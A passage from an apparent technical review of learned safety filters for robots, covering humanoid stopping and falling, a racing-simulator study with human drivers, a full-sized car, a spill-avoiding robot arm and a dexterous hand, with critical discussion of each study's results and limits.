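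For the hardware test, Sun and colleagues recorded five new trajectories on a real G1 and simulated a stop from the recorded states. The network recognised 94% of the states from which the stop failed, but it also rejected 30% of those from which it succeeded. Because the stops were simulated, the test leaves out any differences from a physical stop, which could include friction. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, the network recognised only 75% of the states from which the stop failed, down from 89%, because the robot tended to trip over its own feet as it braked.

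A stricter threshold catches more bad states but causes more false alarms. At the strictest setting tested in simulation, the network recognised 99.4% of the bad states and rejected 38% of the good ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of safety integrity level (SIL) 2 in industrial safety standards. That claim goes too far because a SIL applies to the entire safety function, including the sensors, computer and motors, whereas the 99.4% figure covers only the network's performance on simulated states. Sun and colleagues also leave the rule for switching to the stopping policy to future work, so they haven't tested a complete filter.

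*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a way to decide what the robot should do when someone presses the stop button. Two networks estimate whether the robot can stop. One learns from the outcomes of the stopping policy, and the other learns a reach-avoid value through a Hamilton-Jacobi update. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks predict success. Otherwise, it lets its joints give way against resistance, which softens the fall. The stopping policy and both networks don't depend on the controller that was running before the stop, so an engineer can keep them when the task changes.

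*SafeFall* (2025) has a similar last resort for robots that are still moving. A small network monitors for falls that the robot can no longer prevent, then hands control to a policy trained to limit the damage. Unlike a typical safety filter, which intervenes to keep the robot in the safe set, this policy takes over only after the robot has left it.

### Choosing how to fall

A standard filter has no answer when every available action leads to failure. *FAITH* gives one network both jobs, so that it makes the smallest safe correction when one exists and otherwise limits the harm. The network takes the nominal action and changes all 29 joint commands directly. Its training minimises

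(distance from the nominal action)² + w · max{0, ε − Q(x,u)},

where Q is the learned safety critic, ε is a small safety margin and w is a large weight. If the nominal action is safe enough, the second term is zero and the network should leave the action alone. If no action reaches ε, the second term favours the action with the highest Q, which is the one with the least severe predicted failure.

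In theory, the chosen action's Q is at most D²/w below the best available, where D is the largest distance between two actions and w is the weight. With a single command that ranges over one unit, a weight of 100 keeps this gap within 0.01. With 29 such commands, the same limit requires a weight of 2,900. A trained network adds its own errors. In a simple simulation of a mass on a line, reducing the highest weight to a quarter of its normal value cut the share of safe runs from 100% to almost zero.

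The simulated G1 had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. Falling over did not count as a failure. *FAITH* compares its filter with a control barrier function that changes only the walking velocity and treats the robot as a disc that can change speed instantly. A lower gain makes the barrier function more cautious. The nominal controller used with FAITH's filter was trained with that filter in place, while the one used with the barrier function was trained without a filter. Each figure covers 4,096 runs, and the return measures how well the robot did its task.

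| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

For ordinary walking, the simple velocity filter with a gain of 1 did almost as well as the whole-body filter. After a push, FAITH had the most safe runs, but its lead over the most cautious barrier function was less than one percentage point, which could be chance. FAITH also had a much lower return, because the robot often fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance. In the runs where every method failed, the deepest intrusion into the region averaged 0.15 with FAITH and between 0.17 and 0.18 with the barrier function at its most cautious settings.

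A real G1 robot recovered from a light push while keeping clear of boxes that stood in for a person. After a stronger push, it fell away from the boxes and landed on its legs and torso, because its training had penalised impacts to the head and hands more heavily. The demonstrations show that a whole-body filter can run on a physical humanoid at 50 steps a second, but they did not include counted trials, so we can't use them to estimate how often the filter would protect a person.

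## How well has it worked on cars, robot arms and hands?

A filter in a car may have to share control with a human driver, who will notice every correction. A robot arm can fail in ways that can't be measured as a distance, such as spilling a drink. Researchers have tested reachability filters for both problems, in simulation and on a full-sized car and a real arm. They have also tested a different kind of safety filter on a real robot hand.

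### Sharing the wheel in a racing simulator

*Safety with Agency* compared two reachability filters with people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to race a BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a less powerful Mazda. The margin function was the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever was smaller. The safety critic Q took as input 133 numbers describing the car's recent motion, the track ahead and the nearest opponent.

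Training took more than three weeks because the simulator runs only in real time. The simulator also resets the car to a standstill on the racing line, where there is little to learn about crashes, so each training run started with a racing policy that brought the car up to speed. Random actions, or the actions with the lowest Q-values, then pushed the car towards danger before the fallback policy took over.

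Both filters used the same critic. The "last-resort" filter switched to the fallback when V reached zero. The "human-centred" filter limited how much V could fall in a single step, by requiring

Q(x,u) ≥ 0.7 · V(x).

If V is 1 metre, an action that lowers it to 0.8 passes, but one that lowers it to 0.6 does not. At 30 steps a second, V can still fall by 97% in a third of a second. The limit is therefore about as loose as blending with γ = 11 per second, which acts only shortly before the last moment.

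The human-centred filter tried 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the fallback's, and applied the one closest to the driver's that met the condition. A search over all combinations of steering, throttle and brake could have found smaller corrections, but it made the car less safe. The paper attributes this to errors in the learned Q. A wider search has more chances to find an action that Q wrongly scores as safe.

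The 83 volunteers typically had driving experience but little or no racing experience. Each drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with the human-centred filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), then another five minutes without help. To allow for a placebo effect, the researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the second session.

Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car. The critic had learned from ordinary opponents because a worst-case opponent could swerve into the driver at any moment, which would make overtaking impossible.

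The filters differed more in how they felt to drive with. The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%), but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, with steering, throttle and brake each on a scale from −1 to 1). Drivers with the human-centred filter reported significantly more control and a smoother drive than those with the last-resort filter, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control in the second session than in the first. These drivers apparently minded large corrections more than frequent ones, so a filter's activation rate is a poor guide to how intrusive it feels.

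The paper also concludes, on weaker evidence, that the human-centred filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with driving without a filter. Drivers without a filter reported the most control on average, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, a real difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than no filter, but they answered the two questions about predictability so inconsistently that this result means little.

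In the last session, when everyone drove without help again, average lap times got worse in both filter groups and kept improving in the group that never had a filter. The differences were not significant, but they fit the drone experiments, where controllers that trained with a filter could fly badly without it. People may learn less from mistakes that a filter corrects.

### One value function for many tracks

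The racing critic was trained on one circuit with one level of grip. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* describes a value function that covers many tracks and road surfaces, which was tested on a full-sized electric car. The network's inputs include the friction coefficient, from 0.4 to 2.0, and the strength of the disturbance. It also receives the positions of the left and right edges of the track, relative to the car, at 1-metre intervals for the next 254 metres. It gets no label for the track, so it can evaluate a new one if it was trained on similar bends.

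In simulation, the network was trained on 27 racing circuits and tested on 11 layouts from a skidpad, a paved area for testing how cars handle. The nominal controller was set to drive too fast, and without a filter it left the track in every run. The table compares the new filter with one computed only for a friction of 0.92. Each figure covers 30 runs.

| True friction | Left the track, new filter | Left the track, fixed-friction filter | Average speed, new filter |
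|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 5.3 m/s |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 8.9 m/s |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 13.1 m/s |
| 1.2 | 0% | 43% | 15.0 m/s |
| 1.6 | 0% | 53% | 16.8 m/s |
| 2.0 | 0% | 53% | 18.9 m/s |

The new filter slowed the car on slippery surfaces and let it go faster where there was more grip. The car was at most 0.09 m/s slower than with filters trained on the test layouts, so knowing the track in advance gave almost no speed advantage. There were no failures in thirty runs, but that is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

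These results assume that the filter receives the correct friction. Errors of up to about 0.1 caused no failures in simulation, but larger ones did. Overestimating friction on a slippery road is much more dangerous than underestimating it. With a true friction of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of runs when the filter used 0.92, and in 17% when it used 0.52.

In the hardware test, a professional driver tried to force the real car out of a corridor on a dry skidpad, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and accelerations of around 1 g. The car stayed inside in every session. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands, and near the edge of the safe set it usually steered in the direction opposite to the driver's. The car also stayed inside when the filter assumed a friction coefficient between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface with a coefficient of 0.92. The test did not include the larger friction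 errors that had caused failures in simulation.

This is strong evidence that the filter can resist a hostile driver, although only on one dry surface. The filter worked even though measured accelerations differed from its model by up to 3.2 m/s². However, the car counts as "inside" the corridor whenever its centre of gravity is, so a car 2 metres wide could have nearly a metre of its body outside and still count as safe.

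In the same paper, an automatic racing controller also drove ten timed laps of an oval. The average lap took 18.43 seconds with a filter trained on the skidpad layouts and 18.08 seconds with one trained only on other tracks. The controller had no timed laps without a filter, so the test doesn't measure how much the filter slows the car.

### Learning what a spill looks like

A car's margin function is easy to write down as a distance. For an arm lifting an open bag of sweets, an engineer would need a formula for "about to spill" and equations for how a soft bag moves. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from camera images. Their method relies on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to the robot's actions. For a real Franka Research 3 arm and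 a bag of Skittles, the method had five steps:

1. Record the arm handling the bag. Two cameras recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills.
2. Train the world model. A pre-trained vision network turns the images into a latent state z, and a second network learns to predict the next latent state from the last three states and the robot's actions.
3. Mark the images in which sweets have visibly spilled, and train a classifier l(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for spills. The classifier serves as the margin function.
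4. Learn the safety value and the fallback policy from the world model's predictions, without moving the arm. The update is the usual discounted one, with l(z) as the margin and the predicted z as the next state.
5. While the arm is working, predict the next latent state under the nominal action, 15 times a second. If V at that state is 0.3 or less, use the fallback action instead.

People only have to label spills that have already happened, because the value function identifies which earlier states lead to them. In one simulated run, an arm had to lift a block from between two others. The classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the outer blocks had fallen over, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Because l(z) comes from a classifier, however, V is no longer a distance, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean 30 centimetres of room.

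Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solver could compute the correct answer. Their filter, which received images and the car's heading, wrongly marked 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A reinforcement-learning filter that received the exact state had error rates of 1.1% and 0.8%, respectively. Using images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the training data covered the car's whole environment, and such coverage would be hard to achieve in a kitchen.

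In the block-lifting task, the nominal controller knocked over a block in 36% of 50 simulated runs without a filter and in 20% with one. The share of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter, which estimated the risk of failure, was almost as safe with a strict threshold but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

On the real arm, the nominal controllers were two policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. The good one learned from people lifting the bag safely. The bad one learned from people lifting it by the closed end while the opening was sealed, so it had no examples of what happens when an open bag tips. Each policy made 15 lifts with the filter and 15 without.

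| Policy | Lifts with a spill, no filter | Lifts with a spill, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 11 | 4 |

With the filter, the bad policy still spilled four times, but three of those spills were of a single sweet. Without it, the policy often lost most of the bag. The improvement is too large to be due to chance, even with only 15 lifts. In demonstrations without counted trials, the same filter also corrected a human operator. It blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed a side-to-side movement and did not interfere with a safe grip on the open end.

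Nakamura and colleagues then replayed an unsafe movement with objects that were not in the training data. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar objects, but that the world model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

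### When the predictions are wrong

The M&M's bags illustrate the main objection to this approach, which is that the filter relies on the world model's predictions even in situations not covered by its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example with a simulated car and two forbidden regions. The training data contained no drives into one of the regions. Given a series of actions that led there, the world model predicted images in which the car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions will mark the drive as safe, and further training inside the same world model can't reveal the mistake.

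Their answer is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree. If u now stands for this disagreement and ε for the largest acceptable amount, the new margin function is

min{l(z), κ · (ε − u)},

where the positive number κ sets the scale. The margin is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the networks disagree too much. The value function then treats unfamiliar territory like any other obstacle, so the fallback policy steers away from it in advance. A simple alarm would only report that the robot had already arrived.

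The measure of disagreement has to separate what the networks haven't learned from ordinary randomness. Each network predicts a range of outcomes with probabilities. Seo and his colleagues calculate how spread out the combined prediction is, then subtract the average spread of the individual predictions. The result is zero if all the networks predict the same wide range, as they should for a rolling die, and large if each gives a high probability to a different outcome. The researchers apply this test to the step from one state to the next because the predicted state itself may look normal, like the car in its safe place.

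They set ε using recordings that the networks did not train on, so that a familiar step stays below it with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms, but not how often a dangerous, unfamiliar step gets through, because nobody has examples of such steps to calibrate with. The filter also keeps the robot away from anything new, including harmless things.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real Franka arm, where one task was to protect a Jenga tower while a person controlled the arm remotely. They report that the filter detected hazards early and guided the robot back to familiar, safe behaviour. It might still miss a case like the M&M's if the vision network gives a stiff bag and a soft one nearly the same latent state, because all the predictors could then agree on the same wrong outcome.

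### Describing the hazard in words

The Skittles filter protects against one kind of failure and would need retraining to enforce a different rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter, tested only in simulation, that takes the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box". The vision and language part of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, turns the text, camera images and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers, which the safety critic Q uses as its state. During training, the simulator calculates the margin from the true positions of the objects named in the text.

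The first two tasks were to put a block in a goal area and to wipe up dirt, both without touching the named objects. In the third, the arm had to stack coloured blocks in a given order, and the text named the next block to pick up. The nominal controllers ignored the text. The table shows the results for the version that used camera images, over 50 scenes per task.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter |
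|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Hit a named object | 76% | 46% |
| | Completed the task | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping | Hit a named object | 84% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Picked up blocks in the right order | 0% | 80% |
| | Completed the stack | 0% | 52% |

The filter worked best at stacking, where it could redirect the arm to the right block. In the other two tasks, it prevented fewer than half of the collisions and often stopped the robot from completing the task. Even when the filter for the block-moving task received the exact positions of all the objects, the arm hit a named object in 46% of scenes, so poor vision was not the only cause of the collisions.

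Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter followed the text or avoided everything. They steered the arm towards one of two objects, only one of which the text named. In the block-moving scenes, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%, so the text clearly had an effect. With objects that had not appeared in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the effect disappeared.

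On a real robot, no simulator can calculate the margin, so something else has to determine whether the robot has broken the rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models that interpret pictures and text on 500 images, half of them showing failures. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the failures. Five others detected fewer than one in ten because they labelled almost every image as safe. The researchers conclude that such models could help label training data but were not reliable enough to define failure for a working filter.

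### Keeping hold of a wineglass

A robot hand can drop an object after a tiny slip that no camera would show in advance. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), Chuang, Shah and colleagues studied this with a LEAP hand, which has 16 motorised joints. The hand had to move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb or a rubber duck into one position after another while its palm faced various directions. An object counted as dropped if it was more than 0.3 metres from the hand.

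They compared two reachability filters in simulation. Both used a learned critic and fallback policy. One switched abruptly to the fallback, and the other steered smoothly by the same rule as the human-centred racing filter, with a limit of 0.9 or 0.95 instead of 0.7. They also tested a *residual filter*, which adds a small correction to every command and doesn't use a reachability value at all. At each step until the object falls, it earns a reward of

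1 / (1 + w · average squared correction),

where the weight w sets how strongly it should avoid interfering. With w = 0.5, a correction of 0.1 to every joint command, on a scale from −1 to 1, lowers the reward for that step only from 1 to 0.995, while a drop ends all further reward.

The residual filter learns from runs in which its own corrections are already in effect, so its training data match the situations it will later create. The task policy stays fixed during this training, so it cannot come to depend on the filter. Training the filter takes about four hours, while retraining the task policy takes at least 28. The network also takes the weight w as an input, so an operator can change w after training.

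The table shows the results for the rubber duck, from 1,024 simulated runs of 50 goals each. Runs lasted 500 seconds.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Abrupt switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |
| Smooth, limit 0.9 | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Smooth, limit 0.95 | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Residual | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |

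Smooth steering did better than abrupt switching on every measure, at both settings. Abrupt switching made the hand miss many goals and prevented very few drops. The residual filter did best. Chuang and colleagues suggest this is because drops are hard to predict. A reachability filter must detect danger before it acts, but an object in a seemingly firm grip can slip after a barely visible finger movement. The comparison covers only one object, though, and the reachability filters were sensitive to settings that Chuang and colleagues had to choose themselves.

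Only the residual filter ran on the real hand, in the main test of 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. Hardware tests of safety filters typically include only 10 or 15 runs. When a motion-capture system supplied the object's position, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, and the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the hand relied on a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46, and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%. The wineglass accounted for 40 of those 46 drops, probably because the network often misjudged its position.

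The filter also helped when the arm swung the hand around in ways that training had not included. The hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and in 32 of 40 without it. But the filter reduced performance in longer tasks that involved picking objects up. The hand picked up a rubber duck and set it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 10 with it. Each residual filter also works with only one object and one task policy, so a new controller needs a new filter.
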